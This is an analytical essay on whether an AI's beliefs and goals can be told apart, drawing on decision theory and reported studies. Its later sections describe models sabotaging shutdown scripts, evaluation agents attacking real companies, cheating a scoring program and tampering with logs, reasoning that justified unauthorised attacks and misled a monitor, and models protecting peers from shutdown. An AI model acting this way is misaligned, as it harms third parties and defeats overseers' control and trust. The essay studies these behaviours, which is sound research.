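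Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed how little an observer can learn about an agent from its behaviour alone. They describe the agent's behaviour as a policy $\pi$ and assume that two hidden parts produce it. The reward function $R$ scores each act in each situation between −1 and 1. The planner $p$ turns those scores into acts, and it includes the agent's beliefs, reasoning and mistakes. A planner and a reward function fit the policy if $p(R) = \pi$.

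Suppose the walker takes her umbrella on cloudy days and leaves it at home on clear ones. At least three pairs fit.

| Planner | Score for what she does | Score for doing the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the act with the highest score | 1 | 0 |
| Anti-rational: picks the act with the lowest score | −1 | 0 |
| Indifferent: follows her habit whatever the scores are | 0 | 0 |

A walker's habit can be explained in three ways. She may be rational and do what she wants, she may be anti-rational, wanting the opposite of everything she does and planning so badly that she always gets the worst result, or she may be indifferent and want nothing. We can construct the same explanations for any policy. Because an indifferent planner would produce the same habit from any reward function, the walker's behaviour doesn't rule out any goal.

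This ambiguity is worse than the one between probabilities and utilities in decision theory, which arises even for agents that maximise expected utility. Watching the agent for longer doesn't resolve it, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the whole policy, including what the agent would do in situations that never come up.

An AI that tries to serve someone by watching her could therefore do a lot of harm. Suppose it must decide whether to hand the walker her umbrella, and one choice is worth 1 to her and the other −1. If it knows nothing about her planner, it can't tell from her habits which choice is which. Whichever it picks, she may end up 2 worse off than with the other choice. If it tosses a coin, her expected loss is 1, half the worst possible loss, and no other policy can guarantee a smaller expected loss. A theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues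 extends this limit of one half to the general case.

### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

An obvious objection is that the anti-rational walker is absurd, and that a sensible observer would choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They argue in four steps:

1. Anyone who has a planner and a reward function that fit the policy can compute the policy from them, so the pair can't be much shorter than the policy itself.
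2. A programmer can build each of the three pairs in the table from the policy with a few extra lines, so all three are about as short as a pair can be.
3. The pair that people would find reasonable must also record which acts are mistakes. The policy doesn't contain this information, so the reasonable pair is longer.
4. Reversing the sign of the reward, and making the planner reverse it back, leaves every act the same and adds almost nothing to the program. The reasonable pair therefore has a twin of about the same length with exactly the opposite goal.

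Suppose the walker also leaves her umbrella at home on rainy Sundays. She may want to stay dry but tend to forget it on Sundays, or she may like getting wet on Sundays. The two explanations predict the same behavior and are about equally short. A real person has thousands of such habits, and sorting them into wishes and mistakes takes more information than listing them.

The result depends on the programming language, as does a prior that favours short programs. A conference reviewer of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* also objected that the third step makes a strong assumption about how much information the reasonable pair adds. After reading the authors' response, the reviewer found the argument for that assumption convincing, but still thought the paper's first theorem added little to Everitt's. The fourth step doesn't need the assumption, and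 that step alone prevents an observer from using simplicity to tell a goal from its opposite.

Another reviewer pointed out that existing methods for inferring rewards perform well even though the reward is ambiguous. That is a fair defence if the purpose is to copy a skilled driver, since any reward that produces the same driving will do, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a crash was a mistake.

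### What an observer has to assume

People often agree about when someone is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share some assumptions about goals and planning that they didn't get from behaviour alone. They call these normative assumptions, and think an AI would need them too.

One approach is to allow only a short list of possible flaws and infer the flaws and the goals together. Owain Evans and colleagues did this in 2015 for people who plan only a few steps ahead or who give too much weight to the present. Suppose a man switches off his alarm every morning and goes back to sleep. He may prefer sleeping late, or he may want to get up but lack the willpower. If he starts putting the clock on the far side of the room, weak willpower is the better explanation, because someone who preferred to sleep late would have no reason to move it. But this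 inference works only because the list of possible goals leaves out strange ones, such as wanting to walk across the room every morning.

Engineers can return an AI system to an earlier moment, change what it sees and run it again hundreds of times, which nobody can do with a person. They can also stop it partway and ask what it thinks it is doing. These tests are very useful, but the theorem still applies, because the system's behavior in the reruns and its answers are both part of its policy. Evidence from inside the network is not part of the policy, though someone still has to decide which internal states count as beliefs.

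### An agent that may not have permission

With one strong assumption, that the agent maximises expected utility, we can see what changing the evidence would reveal. Suppose an AI agent in a security exercise finds a computer that may or may not be part of the exercise. Let $p$ now be the probability it assigns to being authorised to attack, $b$ the benefit of an authorised attack, and $c$ the cost of an unauthorised one. It goes ahead if

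$$pb > (1-p)\,c \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad p > \frac{c}{b+c}$$

| | $p$ | $b$ | $c$ | Needs $p$ above | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful agent | 0.9 | 1 | 5 | 5/6 | proceeds |
| Careless agent | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | proceeds |

If neither agent had permission, both have done the same harm. The careful agent was too sure of itself, while the careless one had serious doubts and didn't mind much. An experimenter could tell them apart by giving both information that brings $p$ to 0.7, because the careful agent would then stop and the careless one would carry on.

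In practice, the experimenter can add evidence but can't set $p$. Suppose she adds a warning notice that is $L$ times as likely to appear on a forbidden computer as on a permitted one. Seeing the notice divides the agent's odds of being authorised by $L$. The careful agent starts with odds of 9 to 1 and needs more than 5 to 1 to proceed, so it stops if $L$ is above 1.8. The careless agent starts with odds of 1.5 to 1 and needs more than 1 to 1, so it stops if $L$ is above 1.5. A weaker notice is enough to stop the careless agent because it started closer to its threshold. Treating quick obedience as a sign of a good goal would therefore wrongly rank the careless agent above the careful one.

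Trying many different notices reveals only the value of $L$ at which an agent stops, which is

$$L^* = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{b}{c}$$

An agent with odds of 1.8 to 1 and equal benefit and cost would react to every notice exactly as the careful agent does. To separate belief from goal, the experimenter needs to know either the agent's initial confidence or how much it minds causing harm.

She also has to assume that the agent reads the notice correctly. Suppose she posts a notice with $L = 10$ but the careful agent treats it as if $L$ were 1.5. Its odds fall only to 6 to 1, so it carries on, just as an agent that understood the notice but cared very little would.

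Unmistakable evidence avoids this problem but reveals less, because if $p$ falls to 0, every agent with a cost above zero will stop, however small the cost.

We also learn something when an agent doesn't check whether it has permission. An agent that would otherwise go ahead gains $(1-p)c$ from finding out first, which is 0.5 for the careful agent and 0.4 for the careless one. If it skips a check that takes almost no effort, it is either nearly certain that it has permission or nearly indifferent to the harm. Here too, we can infer only a product of belief and goal from its behaviour.

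### Models that resisted shutdown

In 2025 researchers disagreed about whether some language models wanted to survive. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave models maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut down their machine. Some models sabotaged the shutdown script and carried on. According to TechRepublic's *These AI Models From OpenAI Defy Shutdown Commands, Sabotage Scripts*, OpenAI's o3 did this in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions asked it to allow the shutdown, it still did so in 7 of 100. Models from Anthropic, Google and xAI always complied with that request.

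The sabotage could come from a goal of surviving, or from a goal of finishing the maths combined with a false belief that the user cared more about the answers than about the shutdown. In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda tested both explanations on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They ran each version of the test 1,000 times and counted the model as complying only if it did as instructed straight away.

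| Version | Complied |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| Told in advance to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Told that allowing it takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| Told this, and also that the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Told to shut down only after submitting the answers | 100% |

The resistance disappeared when clearer instructions changed what the model could reasonably think the user wanted. Threatening to replace the model made no difference, although it would have given the model more to lose if it wanted to survive. The same clear instructions also worked on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. When Gemini failed to comply despite the advance warning, its written reasoning always mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress.

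This is good evidence against a strong drive to survive, and the last row of the table seems the most persuasive part. A model that wanted to keep running for its own sake would also have had a reason to resist shutdown after finishing the maths. But the test can't rule out a survival goal in a model that doesn't believe the threat. In 89% of the runs where Gemini failed to comply despite the warning, it wondered whether the shutdown message was part of the real puzzle.

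Palisade Research had meanwhile tried its own clearer instructions, but OpenAI's codex-mini still prevented the shutdown in 47% of tests when told to allow it "even if you have not completed the task". Google DeepMind found that Palisade's wording worked less well than its own in the same test, and took this as further evidence that the models are very sensitive to how people instruct them.

A later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter et al., 2026), covers thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials. It reports that some models interfered with shutdown up to 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction not to. A model seems unlikely to misread such an instruction that often, so ambiguity probably doesn't explain every case. But like Rajamanoharan and Nanda, Palisade's researchers think the models were mostly trying to finish the task,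 and they don't attribute the behaviour to a wish to survive.

A commenter under the DeepMind post thought this was bad enough, because being shut down gets in the way of almost any task. A system that can reason its way to resisting shutdown to finish some maths can do the same for nearly any other goal. On this view, the clear instructions outweighed the model's reason to resist rather than correcting a misunderstanding. A reply distinguished between resisting shutdown because it would disrupt the current task and having a general tendency, acquired in training, to preserve oneself. The first is enough to explain the experiments. This seems to be the right reading of the evidence, but the commenter's worry doesn't depend on a general tendency, because a system that always has a task would always have a task-based reason to resist.

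Someone else suggested that the models act as if they were still in training and a hidden grader was about to mark their answers. If so, the sabotage does come from a false belief about their situation, combined with a goal of getting good marks. But a model whose only goal was to get the maths done would behave in much the same way.

One result fits neither a false belief nor a bad goal very well. Schlatter and colleagues found that models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, the part of the input where developers normally put standing instructions. Putting it there should, if anything, make its priority clearer.

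Fortune (2026) reports a newer University of California study of "peer preservation", in which models act to keep other models from being shut down. Self-interest alone doesn't explain this well. The researchers leave the question open, but suggest that the models may be imitating how people protect one another, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents.

### Lying and being wrong

If a system always reported its beliefs honestly, engineers could ask it whether it had made a mistake. MASK, a benchmark that Richard Ren and colleagues published in 2025, measures models' honesty separately from their accuracy. The researchers first ask a model a factual question in neutral settings and treat a consistent answer as its belief. They then ask about the same fact while giving the model a reason to answer differently, for example by casting it as the press officer of a company with something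 to hide. The model has lied if it contradicts its earlier answer, and is honestly mistaken if it gives the same wrong answer both times. Ren and colleagues found that larger models had more accurate beliefs but were not more honest.

The method assumes that a model's belief stays the same when the setting changes. If pressure changes what the model believes, it will sincerely give two different answers. The distinction between lying and error then leaves out self-deception, which is common in people when a belief is convenient.

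### Agents that attacked real systems

In July 2026 OpenAI found that agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hjalmar Wijk, Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI trying to understand why, and report on their visit in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

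According to Greenblatt's summary, the agents found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept their cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face to find out how the scoring program worked.

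An innocent mistake about the rules doesn't easily explain this behaviour, because an agent that thought its solutions were legitimate would have had little reason to tamper with the logs. At least one agent also called the others' actions malicious and refused to take part, so the available evidence was enough for an agent to recognise the harm. But the investigators describe a narrow goal, passing the test, and nothing in their summary suggests that the agents wanted to harm Hugging Face for its own sake. The investigators' records were also unreliable, since 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed.

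Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, then searched its own records and found three similar incidents. In each, Claude was doing an exercise that required it to find hidden information on a fictional company's system. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access, and they attacked real organisations. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributed most of this to a "false belief" that everything within reach belonged to the exercise. Anthropic saw no evidence that any model had a goal of its own, and considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

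In September Anthropic withdrew that explanation. It said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own account of them. After rerunning parts of the incidents with altered evidence, it concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and pursued their tasks recklessly. The three models differed a good deal.

Claude Opus 4.7 came closest to the agent in the permission example. It knew the company it was attacking was real, but thought the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic's researchers stopped it at various points, it said 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it had authorisation. They then changed the evidence and measured how often it went on to interact with the company's system.

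| What the researchers added | Continued |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A direct message that access was prohibited | 0% |

Evidence that the company was real barely changed the model's behavior, as one would expect if the model already believed this. Its behavior changed a lot when it was given evidence about permission, so its belief about permission was probably affecting what it did. After the notice, most of its remaining activity was harmless browsing.

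That doesn't make the incident an innocent mistake. In one reply Opus 4.7 put the probability that it was authorised at 95%. If that was its real belief, and it was weighing costs against benefits, it went ahead because it judged the harm of an unauthorised attack to be less than 19 times the benefit of finding the answer. That is a low ratio for an attack that included deleting a user's account at a real company. Opus 4.7 also raised the question of permission in only 1.5% of reruns. When the researchers asked who had given it permission, it conceded every time that nobody had, so it could have worked this out earlier by asking itself the same question.

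### Beliefs that follow the goal

The second model, an internal research prototype, did investigate whether the internet it had reached was real. It spent about 50,000 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning on the question and decided that the internet was a complete replica. Anthropic showed the same pieces of evidence one at a time to a fresh copy of the model, which judged that 66% of them indicated a real system. During the incident, the model had judged that only 31% did.

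The prototype's actions did depend on its belief. It eventually recognised the name of a real company and stopped. When Anthropic reran it from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It never stopped when the researchers replaced the company's name with an invented one, and it always stopped when they inserted a sentence into its reasoning saying that the company was real. In another experiment, it also gave up readily when they offered it a way to end the task without penalty.

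In another experiment, the researchers gave the prototype only clear evidence that the systems were real. It left them alone every time, but always began looking for other targets that might be simulated. So it would not attack a system it took to be real, but it kept looking for reasons to think that some system wasn't. When the researchers asked whether its reasoning had been biased, it at least partly admitted every time that it had been.

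The third model, Claude Mythos 5, is the hardest to interpret. It said throughout the incident that it was in a simulation. Fresh copies of it judged that 79% of what it had seen came from real systems, but the original had clearly said so in response to only about 1%. The model could therefore read the evidence correctly, but something about its situation during the incident kept it from doing so.

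Anthropic then strengthened the evidence that the target was real. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to its attack, it now said that the target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%. It went ahead in about 45% of runs with or without the stronger evidence. By the reasoning in the permission example, an agent whose probability changes a lot without affecting its choice is either still far from the threshold at which it would choose differently or doesn't much care about the answer. It's also possible that Mythos 5 didn't believe what it wrote about its target.

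Telling Mythos 5 in a single line that the connection led to the real internet reduced the original form of the attack to 0% of runs. In 22% of these runs, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. The drop to 0% shows that Mythos 5 gave some weight to not harming real systems, but not that it gave this much weight, since even a slight aversion to such harm is enough to stop an agent that has no doubt the systems are real.

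Anthropic also looked for signs of lying. When the researchers told Mythos 5 that its answer was a private note that its operators wouldn't read, the rate at which it admitted that it might be doing real harm rose from 13% to 27%. MASK treats this kind of difference as dishonesty, but most of the answers didn't change. In one exchange, the model put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When the researchers asked why it was going ahead if there was a 5% chance of harm, it lowered its estimate to between 1% and 2%. The question contained no new evidence about the target, so the estimate seems to have changed to fit what the model was already doing. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, though its internal activity weakly suggested that it was less sure than it claimed.

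This is a problem for the inference that a harmful system was either mistaken or had a bad goal. Mythos 5 had a false belief, if its statements were sincere, but it seems to have had that belief because of what it was trying to do. Better evidence would not reliably correct the belief, because the model explained much of the evidence away. Giving it a different task might have corrected the belief without any new evidence. Someone who defends separating beliefs from goals can answer that this is a fault in how the model forms beliefs, and that a better-designed agent wouldn't have it. Engineers can reasonably aim for such an agent, but the defender has then conceded that this model's beliefs and goals can't be changed independently.

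Another of Anthropic's experiments is difficult to describe in terms of beliefs and goals. The researchers inserted a reminder that Mythos 5 should interact only with the systems named in its task. The model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, 55% of the time if it had taken one turn since, and 40% of the time after three turns. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw it in all three models. The model had the same information about its permission in every case, and nobody had given it a new goal. An agent with a fixed probability and a fixed threshold would not become less likely to stop as it took more turns.

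Stated beliefs can also mislead the systems that watch for misbehaviour. One of Anthropic's monitoring programs flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

A model's training history could provide evidence that its behaviour alone can't provide. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators of such incidents to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, and whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. Anthropic examined its own training and didn't find a single cause. Mild forms of biased reasoning appeared in roughly 2% to 4% of training episodes, most often when a model decided that breaking a rule was fine because the tests wouldn't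 check for it. But the rate did not rise during training, which suggests that training was not rewarding the habit directly.

Simulated tests also may not show why a newer model acts harmfully. In Anthropic's simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs. Two later models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%, but only after correctly saying that the environment was simulated. A harmful act in a simulation may therefore come from a true belief and a goal that would be safe in the real world, or from the same biased reasoning that led Mythos 5 to attack real systems. To tell which, researchers would need a simulation that a well-behaved model would believe was real, which Anthropic says is hard to build.

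## Whether trained networks keep beliefs and goals apart

People who see only what a system does can't separate its beliefs from its goals without making assumptions. The engineers who trained it also know what the training made it store, and for some simple systems that is enough to tell whether the system keeps its beliefs and goals apart.

### What a learner stores

Many reinforcement learning systems store one score for each action in each state, as in the Q-learning method that Aronowitz discusses. This score, the action value, estimates how much reward will follow. An action value of 5 may come from a 0.5 chance of a reward of 10 or a 0.25 chance of a reward of 20. If the reward goes up by 2, the action value should rise to 6 in the first case but only to 5.5 in the second. The system can't calculate the new value because it has stored neither the chance nor the reward. It has to try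 the action many more times while the score slowly adjusts.

No part of a system like this functions as its beliefs or as its goals. It may still make exactly the same choices as an agent that has such parts, so the difference appears only when someone changes the reward.

Suppose a robot starts at a junction. It can go left to room C, or right to a second junction that leads to rooms A and B. Room A has a reward of 10, room B has 0 and room C has 5, so the robot learns to go right and then to A. The engineers then announce either that A and B have swapped rewards or that the reward in C has risen to 12.

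| What the robot stores | A and B swap rewards | The reward in C rises to 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Action values | goes right, then to A, and gets 0 | goes right, then to A, and gets 10 |
| Successor representation | goes left and gets 5 | goes left and gets 12 |
| World model | goes right, then to B, and gets 10 | goes left and gets 12 |

A robot with a world model stores where each step leads and keeps the rewards in a separate list. When the list changes, it plans again, so it finds the best route both before and after the change. A robot that stores only action values keeps taking its old route, because it has no separate list of rewards to update.

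The successor representation, which Peter Dayan proposed in 1993, lies between the two. It stores how often the robot can expect to visit each place $s'$ if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its usual policy. Multiplying these expected visits by the rewards gives the action value:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} M(s,a,s')\,R(s')$$

$M$ looks like the robot's beliefs and $R$ like its goal, and this split works when only the reward in C changes. But $M$ records that going right leads to A, because the robot has always gone to A from the second junction. When the rewards in A and B swap, the robot therefore gives going right a value of $1 \times 0 + 0 \times 10 = 0$ and chooses room C. Its stored beliefs include a prediction of its own behaviour, which was accurate only while the robot had a reason to go to A.

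Even a full world model is limited by the robot's experience. If the robot headed for A from early on, it may never have entered room B, in which case it can't plan a route there.

### World models that serve one reward

MuZero, a system from Google DeepMind that plays Go, chess, shogi and Atari video games, does have a world model, but an unusual one. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) summarises the model in three equations:

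$$s^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t) \qquad r^k, s^k = g(s^{k-1},a^k) \qquad p^k, v^k = f(s^k)$$

The function $h$ turns what MuZero has observed into a hidden state, a list of numbers. Given a hidden state and an imagined move, $g$ returns a reward and the next hidden state. From each hidden state, $f$ predicts a policy $p$ (which moves look promising) and a value $v$ (how much reward will follow). Before each real move, MuZero uses this model to search through imagined sequences of moves. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the model is trained to predict rewards, values and policies, and is not required to reconstruct what MuZero would see.

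Grimm (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gives a general definition that covers MuZero. For a policy $\pi$ and a function $v$ that assigns a value to each state, the Bellman update estimates a state's value by looking one step ahead:

$$(T_\pi v)(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\,r(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s')\,\big]$$

Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and functions if they give the same update for every policy and function in the set. The argument for value equivalence is that a system with limited capacity should use that capacity to model what matters for planning. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) notes that a value-equivalent model can ignore parts of the environment that are irrelevant to the task.

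Suppose pressing a button opens a red room half the time and a blue room half the time, and each room gives a reward of 5. A model that predicts the button always opens the red room is value equivalent to the true environment, since both give the button a value of 5 (ignoring the discount $\gamma$). If the rewards change to 10 for the blue room and 0 for the red room, the button is still worth 5, but the model gives it a value of 0, so an agent relying on the model would choose a certain reward of 1 over the button. Although only the goal has changed, an error in the model that was harmless before now leads the agent to choose the option with the lower expected reward.

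A model that has to serve more goals has less room to be wrong about the probabilities. For example, if a function gives 1 to the red room and 0 to everywhere else, its average after a press is the probability of the red room, so a model that has to be right about this function must get that probability right too. With enough functions in the set, the model must get all the probabilities right. How independent a world model is of the agent's goal therefore depends on how many different goals its training covered.

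MuZero's model may be unreliable even for the reward it learned from. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, 2023) reports that the model is poor at evaluating unfamiliar policies. MuZero can still perform adequately because its search favours moves where the model is more accurate, but a new reward would usually require other moves. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a later version, EfficientZero, whose model is also trained to predict its own next hidden state. This may lead the model to track more than the reward requires.

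### Implanting a false belief

A language model first learns to predict text, and later training adjusts which answers it gives. Its designers don't build in separate places for facts and goals. To find out whether the two are separate anyway, researchers have tried to change or measure one at a time.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to change a model's beliefs by implanting 24 false claims, one at a time, in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The claims ranged from plausible news to the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance. They compared three methods: stating the claim in the prompt as convincingly as possible, editing the parts of the network that seem to hold a particular fact, and fine-tuning the model (training it further) on 40,000 machine-written documents written as if the claim were true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

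One of the claims was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. A model that believed this should use the higher temperature when it writes code for a smart oven, and should allow for hotter ovens when it estimates a bakery's maintenance budget. Models given the claim in their prompt and models fine-tuned on documents passed tests like these for most claims, but the edited models did not.

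The researchers then challenged the models, either by telling each one that its training had included something false and that it should answer from first principles, or by having a second model argue against the claim for four turns. The prompted models often gave up the claim, while the fine-tuned ones mostly kept defending all but the most absurd claims and sometimes tried to persuade the opposing model. In a separate test on Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason at length, more reasoning made almost no difference.

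Slocum and colleagues also used probes, simple classifiers trained to read a piece of information from a network's internal activity. A probe that had learned to separate ordinary true statements from false ones usually classified the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. The researchers also implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model and trained a stricter probe to pick out the false ones. It identified most of them, but missed every false claim about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

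This is good evidence that engineers can change what functions as a belief, both in how the model behaves and, for plausible claims, in how it represents them. But the researchers did not measure the model's preferences before and after, so the evidence doesn't show whether those stayed the same. Another possible explanation is that the model had learned to speak from inside a fiction. The model with the false law of gravity used that law in physics problems but could identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text. The stricter probe also relied partly on features that respond to hypothetical scenarios. Slocum and colleagues point out that the probe may only have detected the wording of the documents, which contained more expressions of surprise than normal web pages.

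Models seem to hold a claim less firmly when they accept it for only one conversation. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training a model, on 200 to 500 documents per fact, to accept whatever facts appeared in a marked block of its prompt. This worked better than ordinary prompting, but under repeated push-back the model still gave up the facts more readily than models fine-tuned on documents about a single fact.

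### One belief with several payoffs

A more direct test is to change the goal and see whether the belief stays the same. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, did this with nine models in three domains: deciding whom to test for kidney disease, working out who is lying in the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. In each domain, they asked the models 16 questions about each of 500 cases, some about how likely something was and others about what to decide.

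Most of the decisions came with explicit payoffs in one of three forms. For example, the model might be told to act if the probability is above a third, told that a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm, or told that acting is a bet that wins 2 points or loses 1. An agent that maximises expected utility should treat these as the same problem, because all three give the same threshold for acting, as in the example of the agent that may not have permission. Smolin and Wilder used thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%.

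They then represented the model's belief about each case as a single number, inferred it from some of the answers, and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, these predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions remained accurate for a form of payoff, or a whole domain, that the researchers had left out when fitting their formula. Asking the best models for a probability gave more than 90% of the predictive power of the full method. Weaker models were less consistent and often needed more confidence to accept a bet than to make the same decision in another form.

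This supports the claim that beliefs and goals *describe* capable models well. In the permission example, an observer could infer only the product of confidence and concern, but here the experimenters avoided that problem by setting the payoffs themselves. Because the payoffs came from the prompt, however, the result shows that a capable model can apply somebody else's goal to its own estimate, but not whether any goals it acquired in training are equally separate from its beliefs.

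The result also does not show that the network stores the estimate anywhere. In another experiment, on two models, Smolin and Wilder let each model start reasoning about a case in five different ways and asked it several times for a probability after each start. About half of the variation in a model's answers to the same case came from differences in how its reasoning had started. At least some of what they measured therefore seems to form during the conversation.

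### Utilities fitted to choices

Other researchers have tried to measure the goals that models bring with them. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes and asked which they would prefer. There were 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders and fitted a formula in which every outcome has an average utility $\mu$ and some random variation $\sigma^2$:

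$$\Pr(\text{choose } x) = \Phi(d/s), \qquad d = \mu_x - \mu_y, \qquad s^2 = \sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2$$

$\Phi$ turns the difference $d$, relative to the spread $s$, into a probability of choosing $x$ over $y$. If two outcomes have the same average utility, the model should choose each half the time.

The formula fitted larger models better. The largest models had circular preferences, preferring $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$, in fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its prizes. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models chose the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Some of the fitted values were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

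Probes could predict the fitted utilities from the models' internal activity, and in larger models they did so nearly as well as the formula itself. Mazeika and colleagues take this as evidence that models represent utilities internally. But the fitted utilities already have beliefs mixed into them, so they are not the kind needed to separate goals from beliefs. The prompt called the options "observations about the state of the world" and asked which implied state the model preferred, so the answer depends on what else the model thinks would be true given each observation.

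In one of their own tests, the utility a model gave to a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was roughly the average of the utilities it gave to individual candidates, weighted by how likely it thought each was to win. This is Jeffrey's rule for the desirability of a proposition, so the number would change if the model came to expect a different winner, even if it liked each candidate as much as before. A probe that finds this number has therefore found something more like an action value than a goal.

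Later studies confirm that the formula fits choices of this kind but question how much else it predicts. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), utilities fitted to seven newer models predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting, but the paper concludes that these preferences do not work as incentives. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that models ranked countries differently in different deployment settings. A review, *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), also calls the values elicited from models highly dependent on context.

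Models can also be inconsistent when they answer in numbers. If a model values one hotel room at $150 and another at $120, it should put the compensation for accepting the worse room at $30. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) examines whether one stable utility function, measured in dollars, can reproduce judgments like these, and finds that it cannot.

The fitted utilities describe how a model answers one type of question. The model may rank outcomes consistently in a survey because it has learned which ones people tend to call better, not because it has a goal that it pursues elsewhere.

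### Looking for a map and a destination

In a maze, an agent's beliefs correspond to a map and its goals to a destination. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B to walk to a goal square one step at a time. They used 300 grids that varied in size and number of walls, and always showed the model the whole grid as text. They trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity.

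The best probes identified about 70% to 75% of the squares correctly. They located the agent and the goal roughly but were less accurate for walls. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the map reconstructed from the probes' output, as if the model had been heading for the goal using an imprecise map.

Some of the model's mistakes would be correct moves on any map, just by chance. On an open grid, two of the four moves usually bring the agent closer to the goal, so about half of its mistakes would be correct on a random map. In a maze with only one route, about a quarter would be. The rates in the study were 88.4% on grids with few walls and 37.4% in the densest mazes, so the reconstructed maps seem to beat chance, though not by much in the mazes. The real grid also predicted the model's moves slightly better than the reconstructed one did, at about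 87% against 82.5%. Arghal and colleagues suggest that this is because they reduced each blurred location to a single square.

The destination was harder to identify. When the researchers put a key in a maze that had no door, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. They conjecture that the model had learned to associate keys with progress from text about games. This could be a false belief that the key would help, or a goal of collecting keys that competes with the goal in the prompt, and the experiment does not show which.

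Several of the same researchers went further in *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They used probes to estimate where the model believed it was, and used its moves to fit a value to each position. This let them estimate the belief-action gap, which is the value the model lost by acting against its estimated belief.

For example, suppose an agent is 80% sure that the goal is to the east and 20% sure that it is to the west, and a step in the right direction is worth 1. Stepping east has an expected value of 0.8, and stepping west has an expected value of 0.2. If the agent steps west, the belief-action gap is 0.6. An agent with full information would get 1, so the remaining 0.2 is the value of knowing where the goal is.

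They measured both quantities over 3,194 decisions by GPT-OSS-20B, once by forcing a move immediately and once after the model had reasoned.

| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect information | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Uncertainty of the estimated belief (entropy) | 1.494 | 2.085 |

After the model reasoned, its moves fitted its estimated beliefs better, even though those beliefs had become vaguer. Okcu and colleagues conclude that some failures come from how a model turns information into action, rather than from missing information or bad preferences. In three cases the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it. The model changed its preferred move 682 times while reasoning, and only 14 of those changes coincided with a change in whether any of its reports about the grid was correct.

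The study's weak point is its estimate of the model's values, which predicted only 29.2% of new moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for guessing. A large gap may therefore mean that the researchers estimated the values badly. The beliefs may also only seem vaguer after reasoning, because reasoning could move information about the grid to places the probes did not read.

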